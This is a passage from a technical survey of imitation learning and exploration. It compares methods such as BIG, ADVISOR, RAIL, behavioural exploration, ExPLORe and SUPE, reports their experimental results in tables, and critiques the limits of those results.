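| 1 | 19 | 91 |

Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version, with the goal in one corner of a square, and varied how far the student and the teacher could see. They trained 25 students for each combination and ran each student through 200 episodes. Students came close to the best possible result when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, but did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther. Performance tended to fall as the difference grew, but the largest differences did not always produce the worst students. Weihs and colleagues attribute this to training, which changes the states a student visits, whereas the calculation for the corridor holds them fixed.

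### A solution that needs no reward

Vuorio and colleagues' method, BIG, never receives a reward, even after training. It uses recordings of experts who each knew the hidden condition they faced, such as the tiger's position, and a simulator that draws a new hidden condition for each run. It works in three steps.

1. *Infer what the experts wanted.* BIG assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation. For any set of weights it can work out the long-run value of each action, and it models how consistently experts choose the best one in the same way as Hao and colleagues' deliberateness. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the weights. BIG also infers which hidden condition each expert faced.
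2. *Put a price on exploration.* No expert ever listened, so the recordings contain no evidence about what listening costs, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may penalise it like any other unvisited state. The designer therefore lists the states in which exploring is safe and gives them a reward of k × r_max, where r_max is the highest possible reward and k is a number below 1 with its own prior distribution.
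3. *Solve for the best policy.* The policy takes the whole history as its input. It updates the probability of each hidden condition as evidence arrives, and keeps exploring for as long as better information is worth more than it costs.

One experiment shows why BIG has to infer each expert's hidden condition. Experts walked to a reward by one of two routes. They preferred the route with no penalty, but it was usually closed, so in most recordings they took the other, which had a penalty of 1. A learner that ignored the closures rated the routes as equally good and did not take the penalty-free one even when it was open. A learner that inferred the hidden condition did as well as one trained on the true reward.

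In the tiger problem, the agent listened more and found the gold more often as the average value of k rose toward 1, but at exactly 1 it listened forever. Vuorio and colleagues also built a maze version that the agent saw as an image. There, a range of middle values of k gave about the same results as a hand-written reward. Without the prior on exploration costs, the agent picked its first door at random. These tests are limited because they compared BIG only with inverse reinforcement learning without the prior, and because the researchers gave BIG the correct rule for inferring the hidden condition instead of making it learn one.

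The main objection is that the designer now supplies by hand what the recordings lack. Vuorio and colleagues accept that the problem would be unsolvable otherwise, and the tiger example shows why. If the penalty for listening were 60 instead of 1, the expert's recordings would be the same. But an agent that took the penalty of 60 to get a perfect hint would score −50, which is worse than the −45 it gets by guessing. The same recordings therefore fit one world in which the learner should listen and another in which it should guess, and no algorithm can tell the two apart without outside information.

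Besides the penalty for listening, k, the designer must supply the lowest possible reward, which Vuorio and colleagues set to −100. BIG needs this value because the experts never met the tiger, so their recordings do not show how bad it is. The designer must also know which exploratory acts are safe. If the designer is unsure about k and gives a distribution over it, the final policy depends only on the average, because no reward ever arrives to correct the distribution.

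Still, this is much less than a full reward. The recordings show what the experts were trying to achieve, and the simulator shows what listening reveals. Writing down that looking into cupboards is safe and takes little effort is far easier than defining good housekeeping. The exact numbers may not matter much. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 10 instead of 100, the best rule with 85% reliable hints would be to wait for a lead of two instead of three. A mistake in the list of safe acts is probably the most dangerous kind, since the agent will use whatever is on it. Vuorio and colleagues suggest drawing up the list from the behaviour of other agents that are safe but not expert, but leave this to future work.

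### Copying only what the learner can reproduce

If a reward is available during training, the learner can use it where imitation fails. ADVISOR, a method from Weihs and colleagues, sets the weight on imitation separately for each state. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using only what the learner can see, and measures how far this policy's predictions are from the expert's choice. The weight on imitation is w = exp(−α·d), where d is that distance and α is a hyperparameter. The remaining weight, 1 − w, goes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

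For a teacher that always picks one action, w is the probability that the auxiliary policy gives that action, raised to the power α. With α = 4, imitation gets a weight of 0.81 when that probability is 95%. When it is 50%, as at the tiger's doors, the weight is 0.06, so the learner relies mostly on the reward.

One test has four doors. The first always gives a reward of 1 but opens only with one of 59,049 possible ten-digit codes. Of the other three, one gives 2 and the others give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. A student trained only to imitate the teacher picks among those three at random and averages −2/3. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0 because it learned to avoid those three doors but never found the code. The best combination of imitation and reinforcement learning without adaptive weights scored −0.17. ADVISOR scored 1, the most that a student without the teacher's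 knowledge can expect, probably because the student could consult the teacher in any state it reached. Once it had learned from the reward to go to the coded door, it could copy the code.

Another test resembles the tiger problem more closely. The student has to cross a field of lava in the dark and can turn on the lights with a switch. The teacher knows the whole map and never touches the switch. ADVISOR averaged 0.8 out of a possible 1, and every other kind of method scored 0.

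Weihs and colleagues designed these tasks to produce an imitation gap. Such examples prove that imitation can fail even with unlimited data and perfect training, but they don't show how often it fails in practice. Two standard navigation tasks in simulated buildings are more informative, although two tasks are far too few to establish a general rate. In both, the teacher follows the shortest path on a full map, while the student sees only camera images. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes at the end of training.

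| Task | Imitation alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Both, fixed weights | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a point whose direction and distance the student knows | 76.7 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 88.2 |
| Find an object of a given kind | 13.6 | 31.6 | 19.8 | 29.9 |

Imitation did nearly as well as reinforcement learning when the student knew where to go, but much worse when it had to search, which a shortest-path teacher never demonstrates. On the search task, reinforcement learning alone finished slightly ahead of ADVISOR. The teacher mainly helped ADVISOR learn faster. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR succeeded in 22.7% of episodes, compared with 11.1% for reinforcement learning alone.

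### Changing the teacher instead

When the teacher is a program, its designers can train it to use only what the student will also be able to observe. RAIL, the method of Mammadov and colleagues, does this without anyone having to specify what information the two share. One network turns the teacher's observation into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the student's. The networks are trained to produce similar lists for the same moment and different lists for different moments. Information that only one side has doesn't help match the lists, so the networks tend to discard it. The teacher then learns a policy by reinforcement learning with only its list as input, and the student later runs the same policy on its own list.

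In the *Corners* task, the goal is one of four corners of a grid, and only the teacher observes which one. Mammadov and colleagues tried to infer the goal from the teacher's list and were right 25.4% of the time, which is about chance. The restricted teacher therefore has to search the corners itself, and the student learns to search them too.

In *TunnelVision*, the agent crosses a grid full of obstacles. The teacher sees every neighbouring cell, but the student sees only the three in front of it. The other tasks are navigating a 3D environment (*CollectHealth*) and controlling a simulated running body from partly masked images (*QuarterCheetah*). The table gives the student's success rate for the first three tasks and its total reward for the last.

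| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| Asking the teacher in states the student reaches (DAgger) | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| Reinforcement learning with a pull towards the teacher (COSIL) | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −308 |
| Penalising the teacher for actions that are hard to copy (SITT) | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
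| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning by the student, no teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

Two further tests suggest that private information caused the failures. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's observations, all the rival methods matched the teacher or came close. When they let the reward reshape the networks that produce the lists, private information became useful again. The student's success on Corners then fell from 100% to 28%, while the teacher's stayed at 100%.

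In the last row of the table, a student with no teacher did as well as RAIL on Corners and TunnelVision, and better than every other method that had a teacher. RAIL also needs a reward to train the teacher, and paired observations from the teacher and the student at every moment. Mammadov and colleagues tested it only in simulation. Nobody can retrain a human demonstrator in this way, but the same principle suggests having robot operators work only from what the robot's sensors pick up.

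### When the learner sees too much

A learner can also go wrong because of extra information in its own input. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the light predicts braking well in the recordings. A clone can learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road, nothing prompts it to start braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes. This is *causal confusion*, which means mistaking something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. An identical network trained with the dashboard hidden drives well, because it has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

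*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* points out that the hazard on the road causes both the braking and the dashboard light. This links causal confusion to the imitation gap. Choosing the right inputs can fix the confusion if the learner can see the hazard. A learner that can't see it still won't know when to brake, even with the dashboard hidden.

The usual check is to test how well the clone predicts expert actions in recordings held back from training. This does not catch the error, and clones that make it may even score better. When de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action on the screen in the game Pong, the clone predicted the expert's actions better but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment in a realistic video game. Adding the car's past positions as an input improved the clone's predictions, but the clone drove about half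 as far and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

Their remedy is to train one network that can act with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then run it with different subsets, record the total reward of each episode, and use a regression to find which inputs to keep. On two simple control tasks, this took tens of episodes. On Pong and one other Atari game, it recovered all the performance lost to the misleading cue. They can also query the expert instead of using rewards, which worked on the simple tasks but not on the Atari games. Either way, the recordings alone were not enough, and de Haan and colleagues tested the remedy only on cues they had planted themselves.

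Later papers try other remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) trains the policy against a second network that predicts the misleading cue, which encourages the policy to discard it. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to direct the clone's attention. *CUPID* (2025) changes the data instead. In one test, a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top, but each motion had mostly been recorded against its own background colour. The method traced the failures to recordings of horizontal pulls against a white background. Rebalancing the data brought the success rate to 84%.

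Experiments on real robots suggest that the underlying problem is too little data. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory. Adding past camera images to its input lowered success from 11% to 0% when it had to find a key in one of six drawers, and from 40% to 25% when it had to scoop two handfuls of marshmallows. On the other two tasks, success rose from 0% to 5% and from 6.5% to 21%. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the demonstrations cover very few of them, and after a mistake or two the robot's history is unlike any in its training data.

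Training a network to track the information it needs can make it perform worse, which suggests that the problem is not only that it attends to the wrong things. In a simulated task of entering a seven-digit password, Sobol Mark and colleagues explicitly trained the network to report how many buttons it had pressed, which is what it needs to remember. Its counts improved on new expert recordings, but on its own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

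The paper's own method reduces the variety of histories by keeping only the current image and a few key frames, such as the moment a drawer opened, which a vision-language model picks out. It succeeded 54% of the time on average across the four real tasks, compared with 32% for the best earlier method. On the one task tested with different amounts of data, the policy with the full history caught up once it had enough demonstrations, as one would expect if the problem was that the demonstrations covered too few histories.

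### Demonstrators who have to find out for themselves

Unlike the recordings in the tiger problem, those in the drawer task contain a search. A robot without memory copied the individual movements but kept opening and closing the same drawer. With key frames as memory, it could search the drawers without returning to ones it had checked. When demonstrators lack the same information as the learner, their recordings include the exploration the learner needs, but the learner must be able to use what happened earlier, as the demonstrators did.

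In the tiger problem, a clone's reward depends heavily on how much it remembers. Suppose the demonstrator does not know where the tiger is and follows the best rule for 85% reliable hints, which is to listen until one door leads by three. A clone that remembers every hint can copy this exactly and earn 5.2. A clone that remembers only the latest hint cannot tell a lead of one from a lead of three. In the recordings, about 24% of hints are followed by an opened door, so this clone opens a door after any hint with that probability. It finds the gold only 85% of the time and earns about −10.7, still much better than the −45 it would earn by copying an expert who knew where the tiger was.

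Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, extend this idea to learning itself. They run a reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and save the full history of what it does, from its first attempts to its final skill. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each action from the history before it. Because behaviour improves over each history, the transformer must work out how the next attempt should differ from earlier ones to predict accurately. Given a new task, it improves by trial and error while its parameters stay fixed.

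One test used a bandit with ten arms and 100 trials. The learning histories came from a standard algorithm that favours arms whose rewards might still turn out to be high. The reward was usually under an odd-numbered arm during training and under an even-numbered arm in a second test. The network trained on learning histories could learn the familiar kind of task, and it handled the reversed kind better than a model trained by reinforcement learning across many tasks. An identical network trained only on expert play, which contains few examples of what to do after a bad choice, did poorly on both.

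Algorithm Distillation needs recordings that show learning in progress on many different tasks, including the early failures that people collecting demonstrations would normally throw away. An ordinary clone trained on the same recordings would reproduce those failures along with the successes. The network's memory must also span several attempts, because a shorter memory would not capture any improvement between them. The network receives the reward at every step, both in training and afterwards, so the method does not directly solve the reward-free problem.

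Other feedback might replace the reward. If the recordings included waiters who first offered the wrong cup, saw the guest shake their head and tried another, a robot could learn to respond to the headshake, which it can see without anyone defining a reward. Most collections of demonstrations contain few such episodes, so behavioural exploration is instead designed to produce varied attempts from ordinary expert recordings.

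## Experiments that turn demonstrations into a reason to explore

A robot trained by behaviour cloning on demonstrations of people fetching cups will usually reach for the cup they chose most often, even if the person it is helping has just rejected that cup. Wagenmaker and colleagues designed *behavioural exploration* to avoid this repetition. It uses supervised training, as behaviour cloning does, but gives the policy two extra inputs: the states it has already visited and a number that sets how much it should explore beyond them next.

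### Trying the expert's rarer choices

Suppose two routes lead to two different goals, and the expert takes the second route with a small probability p. A perfect clone takes the second route with the same probability on every attempt, so it needs 1/p attempts on average to take it once, or 20 if p is 5%. A policy with a memory of taking the first route can take the second on its next attempt. Memory also helps when no choice is rare. If the expert picked evenly among ten cups, a clone would need about 29 attempts on average to try them all, while a policy that never repeated a choice would need ten.

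Training such a policy requires a measure of how much ground a set of states covers. The method first turns each state s into a list of numbers φ(s), called its features. For a set h of visited states, coverage is

cov(h) = 1 / tr[(Λ(h) + λI)⁻¹], with Λ(h) = Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the states in h, I is the identity matrix, tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite. If there are few enough states to count, the formula simplifies to

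cov(h) = 1 / Σ [1 / (N(s) + λ)],

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and the sum runs over all states.

In an environment with two rooms, ten visits and λ = 0.01, coverage is about 2.5 if the visits split evenly, 0.91 if they split nine to one, and 0.01 if one room gets them all. The least visited state dominates the sum, so going there raises coverage most. In larger problems, hardly any state is visited twice, and coverage instead measures how well the visited states span the feature space.

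Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a state s and the expert's action a from a recording.
2. Draw a history h from randomly chosen recordings, as if the robot had already visited those states.
3. Compute the coverage of h together with τ, the states that the expert went on to visit after s.
4. Adjust the policy to make a more probable, given s, h and that coverage value.

Training therefore maximises the average of log π(a | s, h, cov(h ∪ τ)), which is the cloning objective with two more inputs. If h already contains the first route, combined coverage is low for recordings in which the expert repeats that route and high for recordings of the second route, and the network learns this association. At run time, the robot's own past states serve as the history, and the designer sets the coverage input high to get new behaviour or low to repeat earlier behaviour.

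Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this can be the best strategy. In a deterministic environment where only the last state of each attempt matters, a policy always given the highest achievable coverage as its target reaches a new final state on every attempt until it has reached all of the expert's. The proof assumes exact probabilities, which a trained network only approximates.

The method only changes the probabilities of actions the expert takes, so an action the expert never takes keeps a probability of zero, however much coverage the designer requests. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open how to use demonstrations when a task requires going beyond them.

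### Hidden tasks and a real robot arm

Libero-90 is a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, such as putting a frying pan on a stove, with 50 human demonstrations of each. The tasks take place in 21 scenes, each of which allows two to seven tasks. In the main test, Wagenmaker and colleagues picked a task without specifying it to the policy, and counted a success if the policy completed it within 15 attempts. In a second test, they specified the task and allowed six attempts.

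| Policy | Task hidden, 15 attempts | Task specified, 6 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural exploration | 82.4% | 99.3% |
| Cloning | 59.0% | 97.7% |
| Cloning with random noise added to each action | 68.4% | 95.0% |
| Cloning with past observations as input | 64.3% | 80.4% |
| Cloning, told to do a random task on each attempt | 35.9% | not tested |

When the task was hidden, behavioural exploration needed between a third and a half as many attempts as cloning. Random noise also helped in this case, but it lowered success when the task was known, probably because it pushed the arm away from movements that work. The last row looks like a weak comparison. Picking at random among seven tasks would find the right one within 15 attempts about 90% of the time, so the low score suggests that many of the random instructions belonged to other scenes.

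Giving an ordinary behavioural cloning policy its past observations reduced its success on known tasks by 17 percentage points, a kind of harm associated with causal confusion. Behavioural exploration also uses a history, but this did not harm it, probably because its training histories come from randomly chosen recordings and so rarely show what the expert was doing a moment earlier.

In these tests, the features came only from the arm's position readings, so an attempt counted as new ground if the arm moved differently. This worked because most tasks in a scene take the arm to different places. It would probably work less well if two tasks required the same movement with different objects.

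The real-world test used a WidowX robot arm and a policy trained on more than 60,000 recordings of people operating such arms remotely. The researchers put two objects in front of the robot and gave it five attempts to touch both. They ran eight trials in each of three scenes. Behavioural exploration succeeded roughly 40% more often than cloning and needed about two fewer attempts on average, counting a failed trial as six attempts. In two of the three scenes, cloning never succeeded.

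Behavioural exploration had a similar advantage over OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot policy that follows instructions given in words and has about 100 times as many parameters. OpenVLA has no memory of earlier attempts, so this comparison tests whether its behaviour happens to vary, and it mostly did not. When told to "pick up the silver pot" with two silver pots on the table, it touched the right-hand pot in seven of eight attempts. When asked for "the other silver pot", it touched the right-hand pot in four attempts, touched the left-hand pot in two and missed both in two.

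Another experiment suggests that the policy needs its memory to explore widely. In a simulated maze, the policy reached areas that rarely appear in the recordings, including a corner that the clone missed. When the researchers replaced its history with the starting state alone, it stayed mostly in the middle of the maze.

Behavioural exploration used no task reward in any of these tests, since the success detectors only measured success. It also did not need to find anything new, because every hidden task in Libero-90 had 50 demonstrations. The results show that it reaches rarely demonstrated states sooner than a clone does, but they do not show whether it can reach useful states that nobody demonstrated.

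### Recordings as a head start

An agent that also learns from its own attempts can depart from the expert's behaviour. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ExPLORe, a method for tasks with a sparse reward. The agent starts with reward-free recordings of states and actions from the same environment and has to find the reward by acting.

ExPLORe fills in the missing rewards with optimistic guesses. As the agent acts, one network learns to predict the task reward, and random network distillation measures how unfamiliar each state and action is to the agent. The label for a recorded step is the sum of the two:

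guessed reward = predicted task reward + unfamiliarity.

The agent then trains on both its own experience and the relabelled recordings. At first it has visited none of the recorded places, so the guessed reward is high for all of them. When it reaches one and finds no reward, the guess for that place falls, and the agent heads for others. If it finds the reward, the guess stays high and the recordings help it learn to return.

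An ordinary novelty bonus applies only to states the agent has already reached, so the agent explores along the edge of what it has seen. ExPLORe also gives a bonus to recorded states far beyond that edge, and the recordings show which actions lead there. Li and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated tasks: six mazes, three tasks for a robot hand, and three for an arm that works from camera images. It often learned about as fast as the best earlier method given the same recordings with their true rewards.

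*Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces SUPE, which uses the recordings both to learn skills and to train a policy that chooses among them. Before the agent acts, SUPE cuts the recordings into short segments of equal length. An encoder network compresses each segment into a code z, and a second network, the skill policy, learns to reproduce the segment's actions from the current state and z. Each code stands for a skill, such as walking forward or turning. While the agent acts, a high-level policy picks a new code at fixed intervals and the skill policy carries it out. SUPE also relabels the recorded segments with optimistic rewards, as ExPLORe does for single steps, so the high-level policy can learn from them too.

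Skills shorten a long search. In the diver's grid with 50 rows, random presses almost never reach the chest. If the recordings supplied just two skills, "ten moves left" and "ten moves right", the diver would need only five correct choices, and random choices would succeed once in 32 attempts. But the skills stay fixed after the first stage, so a diver limited to those two could never reach a chest that required alternating left and right with every move.

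Wilcoxson and colleagues tested SUPE on 42 sparse-reward tasks, including steering a simulated humanoid through mazes, pushing a football with a four-legged "ant", and manipulating kitchen objects with an arm. SUPE consistently outperformed earlier methods, none of which used the recordings both to learn skills beforehand and to train the high-level policy afterwards.

Wagenmaker and colleagues compared both methods with behavioural exploration in short runs. In one test, the ant had to find goals in a medium and a large maze within 20,000 steps, or roughly 27 to 40 attempts. In the other, an arm had 3,000 steps to complete several kitchen tasks. The recordings had their rewards removed. HILP is another method that learns skills from recordings, and RND is random network distillation without recordings.

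| Method | Maze goals reached | Maze regions visited | Kitchen tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural exploration | 55.6% | 24.1 | 92.2% |
| Cloning | 28.5% | 20.1 | 30.6% |
| SUPE | 19.5% | 17.0 | 95.6% |
| HILP | 12.8% | 18.9 | 91.3% |
| ExPLORe | 0% | 3.6 | 7.5% |
| RND | 0% | 3.5 | 8.1% |

These runs measure how quickly a method searches rather than how well it eventually performs. SUPE, HILP, ExPLORe and RND all improve by gradually adjusting their networks, which takes many more steps than this test allowed, while behavioural exploration only has to add its latest attempts to its input. Wagenmaker and colleagues also shortened the maze episodes, because even random wandering works well with more time. In the kitchen, the two methods based on skills did about as well as behavioural exploration. But in the maze, plain cloning found more goals than any of the reinforcement learning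 methods, so much of the early advantage came from moving like the recorded ant.

### What the benchmark recordings already contain

These results are weak evidence that recordings help agents discover new things, because the recordings already show how to walk to many parts of the maze. According to Li and colleagues, the recordings show the ant walking between many different starting points and destinations in the same maze in which the agent is tested. The agent mainly has to find out which part of the maze holds the reward.

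The recordings for the robot hand include a few expert solutions of the task the agent has to learn, along with many attempts by a cloned policy. The recordings for the camera-guided arm mostly show separate stages of a longer task. The arm tasks come closest to requiring something new, since the agent has to join these stages, but most of the states along the way are familiar from the recordings.

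The theory of reward-agnostic fine-tuning predicts large savings when recordings cover most of a maze, because σ, the share of the best policy's steps that the recordings miss, is then probably close to zero for any goal in the maze. Success in such a maze does not show what happens when σ is large, as it would be if the goal lay in a wing that no recording entered.

ExPLORe and SUPE can both, in principle, reach places that the recordings don't contain. ExPLORe's agent chooses its own actions and receives the task reward, and SUPE's agent can combine familiar skills in an unfamiliar corridor. However, both methods apply their optimistic labels to recorded states, which draws the agent towards those states. The agent has to rely on ordinary exploration to go further. SUPE also adds a novelty bonus to the agent's own experience, which Wilcoxson and colleagues found sped up learning.

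### Learning a bonus from the demonstrator

Another group of methods turns demonstrations into an exploration bonus. In *Show Me the Way*, Hussenot, Dadashi and colleagues (2020) argued that people do not explore exhaustively and have motives besides novelty, such as safety, style or fun. They used inverse reinforcement learning to extract a bonus reflecting these motives from the demonstrations, and added it to the task reward in environments too large to search completely.

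Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Learning About Progress From Experts*, built a bonus from the order of events in a recording. Their method, Explore Like Experts, trains a network on pairs of observations from the same recording to predict how many steps apart they are. For observations at steps i and j, the target is

sgn(j − i) · log(1 + |j − i|),

which is positive if j comes later and negative if it comes earlier. The logarithm keeps very long gaps from dominating. The network needs no actions or rewards, so ordinary screen recordings are enough.

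The agent then receives the task reward plus 0.01 times the progress that the network predicts over the last eight steps. The network predicts more progress for changes that take experts a long time, such as reaching a deeper level, so the agent earns more by making these changes quickly. Comparing the current screen with the start of the game worked much worse, because there are too many routes between distant points for the network to predict well how far apart they are.

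The main tests used NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon and can choose from 121 actions. A full game can take an experienced player more than 24 hours. Bruce and colleagues used 16,478 sessions by ten of the best players on a public server, totaling about 184 million steps. They trained each agent for a billion steps. Some tasks gave frequent rewards, such as one point for each new dungeon tile, while others gave a single reward for reaching a milestone, such as finding a character called the Oracle several levels down.

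The progress bonus did about as well as the other methods on tasks with frequent rewards. On four tasks with sparse rewards, it led agents to rewards, while the other methods, including random network distillation and three ways of imitating the same recordings, found none. The sparse tasks were also hard for people. For example, an intermediate player found the Oracle in 48% of 170 games. The agents pursued progress more aggressively than the human players did, and Bruce and colleagues describe the agents' play as relatively reckless.

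More recordings did not always help. For finding the Oracle, sessions by the top ten players worked better than sessions by the top 100, which contained about three times as many steps. The smaller set probably worked better because a larger share of it was early play, which the task requires.

A simpler experiment shows how an agent can do better than its demonstrators. On a grid of 200 by 200 cells, the demonstrator moved at random 97.5% of the time and towards the goal the rest of the time. The random moves cancelled out over many recordings, so the network learned that progress meant moving towards the goal. An agent with this bonus took much more direct paths than the demonstrator. Without the bonus, an agent had not come close to the shortest path after 20,000 episodes.

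That works because the demonstrator's errors had no pattern. If every demonstrator took the same long way round, each step of the detour would look like progress, and the bonus would encourage the agent to take it too. When the game's clock was visible, the network relied on it almost entirely to measure progress, and the agent explored poorly because the clock advances whatever the agent does. Bruce and colleagues therefore hid the clock. They also warn that the method does not suit tasks such as balancing a pole, where the goal is to keep things as they are.

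Every NetHack dungeon is new, so the agent reached maps that no recording contained. But experts regularly pass the milestones used, and the agent received the task reward throughout. The experiment shows that a bonus can carry over from one dungeon to another, but it does not show that the bonus leads to kinds of success missing from the recordings.

### A bonus for resembling the demonstrator

Malomgré and Simoens also use recordings without actions, but ignore the order of events. They train several autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then try to reconstruct it, on states that the demonstrator visited. Another network sets each autoencoder's weight for a given state. The combined reconstruction is accurate for states like the demonstrator's and poor for others. The agent gets the full bonus when the reconstruction error is below a lower threshold and none when it is above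 an upper one. In between, the bonus falls exponentially as the error rises. Unlike a novelty bonus, this one rewards states that would be familiar to the demonstrator.

The recordings were deliberately limited to every fifth state from at most ten demonstrations per task. The table shows results for three simulated bodies that had to move forward, with demonstrators who were not the best available. Agents trained only on the bonus first practised from states in the demonstrations.

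| Simulated body | Demonstrator | Task reward alone | Bonus alone | Task reward and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,150 | 4,201 | 4,558 | 5,047 |
| Ant | 4,443 | 3,604 | 3,865 | 5,020 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,582 | 11,225 | 5,275 | 10,829 |

With both the task reward and the bonus, the agent beat the demonstrator on all three bodies, so it must have found faster movements than those in the recordings. On HalfCheetah, the improvement came from the task reward, since the agent did slightly better with that reward alone. With the bonus alone, the agent beat the demonstrator only on Walker2d.

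The bonus helped most when rewards were rare. When the tasks rewarded only passing a checkpoint, an Ant agent scored about 4 with the task reward alone, 531 with the bonus alone and 527 with both. Adding random network distillation to the task reward gave a score of about zero. On the other two bodies, the bonus alone also gave the highest average score, although results varied widely between runs.

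Without a task reward, the agent cannot detect when the bonus fails. With an excellent demonstrator on HalfCheetah, agents trained on the bonus alone scored −326, compared with 11,217 for agents trained on the task reward alone. The autoencoders recognised the demonstrator's states near the start but not farther along, so the agent stayed near the start. Another test, on Ant, varied how closely a state had to resemble the recordings to earn the full bonus. Agents with the strictest and loosest thresholds collected nearly the same total bonus, 920 and 917, but scored 4,139 and −1,813 on the task.

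A bonus that depends only on the state can change the best policy for the task, as an example from Malomgré and Simoens shows, even though they offer a proof that it cannot. In the example, six states lie in a row. Each of the first three gives a bonus of 1, and the last ends the episode with a bonus of 1 and a task reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays among the first three states forever collects a discounted total of 100, while one that goes straight to the end collects about 13. The proof wrongly treats the total bonus as the same for every policy, when it depends on which states a policy visits.

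Letting the bonus fade to zero, as they recommend, restores the original goal. But the agent may still have spent its early training in the wrong place, and the right rate of fading depends on how good the demonstrator was. They chose a fast rate for HalfCheetah because they already knew its demonstrator was poor.

### Rewarding departures from the demonstrations

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, do the opposite and pay the agent to leave the demonstrated paths. Their method, Imitation Learning with Double Exploration, adds up three rewards, none of which comes from the task:

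- An *imitation* reward is high when a second network, trained to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, mistakes one for the other.
- A *departure* reward comes from a model that learned from the demonstrations to predict the next state. The worse its prediction, the higher the reward, so the agent earns more where events differ from those in the recordings.
- A *variety* reward is high for states that are unlike the others in the agent's latest batch of experience.

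The researchers tested the method on six Atari games with very little data. Each demonstration was the first tenth of a trained program's play before it lost its first life. The agents never received the game score during training, yet they averaged 5.33 times the demonstrator's score and beat it in all six games. Scoring that high requires surviving and playing well beyond the recorded fragment, so this is the clearest case here of an agent without a task reward reaching useful states that were not in its data.

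Removing rewards one or two at a time shows where the gain came from.

| Rewards used | Average score, relative to the demonstrator | Games in which the agent beat the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Imitation and variety | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Imitation and departure | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Departure | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| Departure and variety | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| All three | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

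Nearly all of the improvement depends on the departure reward. Imitation added little, and the differences among the last three rows may be due to chance. In Q\*bert, for instance, the full method averaged 70,566 points over ten runs with a standard deviation of 75,310. The main comparison also lacks a curiosity-driven agent without demonstrations. Since curiosity alone is enough to learn many Atari games, the demonstrations may have contributed less than the headline figure suggests.

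The gains were smaller on four simulated control tasks, where novelty and success are less closely linked. Compared with the departure reward alone, the full method raised the average score from 1,447 to 1,878 on one task, but only from 997 to 998 on another. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes seeking novelty is the right approach to the task. They also prove that a version of the algorithm that needs more computation gets steadily closer to the best policy for their combined objective. The proof does not cover the version they tested, nor does it guarantee success on the task itself.

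Another weakness of the departure reward is that it never wears off for a surprising event, because the prediction model stops learning before the agent starts to act. A television showing static would be as rewarding on the thousandth visit as on the first. In a household, most departures from what people do are also mistakes, so a robot rewarded for events that the recordings predict poorly could earn its reward by dropping a cup.

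## Uncertainty learned in advance as a guide to where to explore

A bonus for leaving the demonstrated paths rewards all departures alike, whether the recordings show clearly what to do or hardly cover the situation. An agent could be more selective if it estimated its uncertainty before acting, then copied the demonstrator where recordings are plentiful and varied its behaviour where they are sparse. Such an estimate, learned from existing data, is called a *pretrained uncertainty estimate*. How much it helps exploration depends on what uncertainty it measures.

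### The demonstrator, the environment and the outcome

Suppose a robot is trained on 300 recordings of people carrying a cup around a table, and all of them pass on the left. It can predict with near certainty that the next person will go left. But it has no data on the right side, where the floor may be wet, so its predictions of how the environment would respond there remain uncertain. Its estimate of how good the outcome would be is also uncertain. Even if new data showed that the route on the right was dry and shorter, that data would not show whether people care about speed or stay off that side to avoid disturbing someone.

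Another 300 recordings of people going left would reduce the robot's uncertainty about which way people go, but would add no data about the floor on the right.

A robot can also be uncertain about what the demonstrator would do when it has nothing else to learn. If it has an exact floor plan and is told to take the shortest route, it can plan that route without knowing which way people walk, and varying its route would only waste time. Some unpredictability, like the television's static, also leaves nothing to learn. If the robot has seen 150 people go left and 150 go right, it already knows the odds well, even though it can't predict which way the next person will go.

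An agent can estimate its uncertainty about the demonstrator from recordings of states and actions alone. Estimating uncertainty about the environment requires examples of what follows different actions, and estimating uncertainty about outcomes requires rewards, as in the Thompson sampling methods that combine a demonstrator's choices with observed rewards. For an agent that has only recordings, uncertainty about the demonstrator is therefore the easiest kind to estimate, although it is the least useful for judging whether a better behavior exists.

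### When an exact copy loses an action

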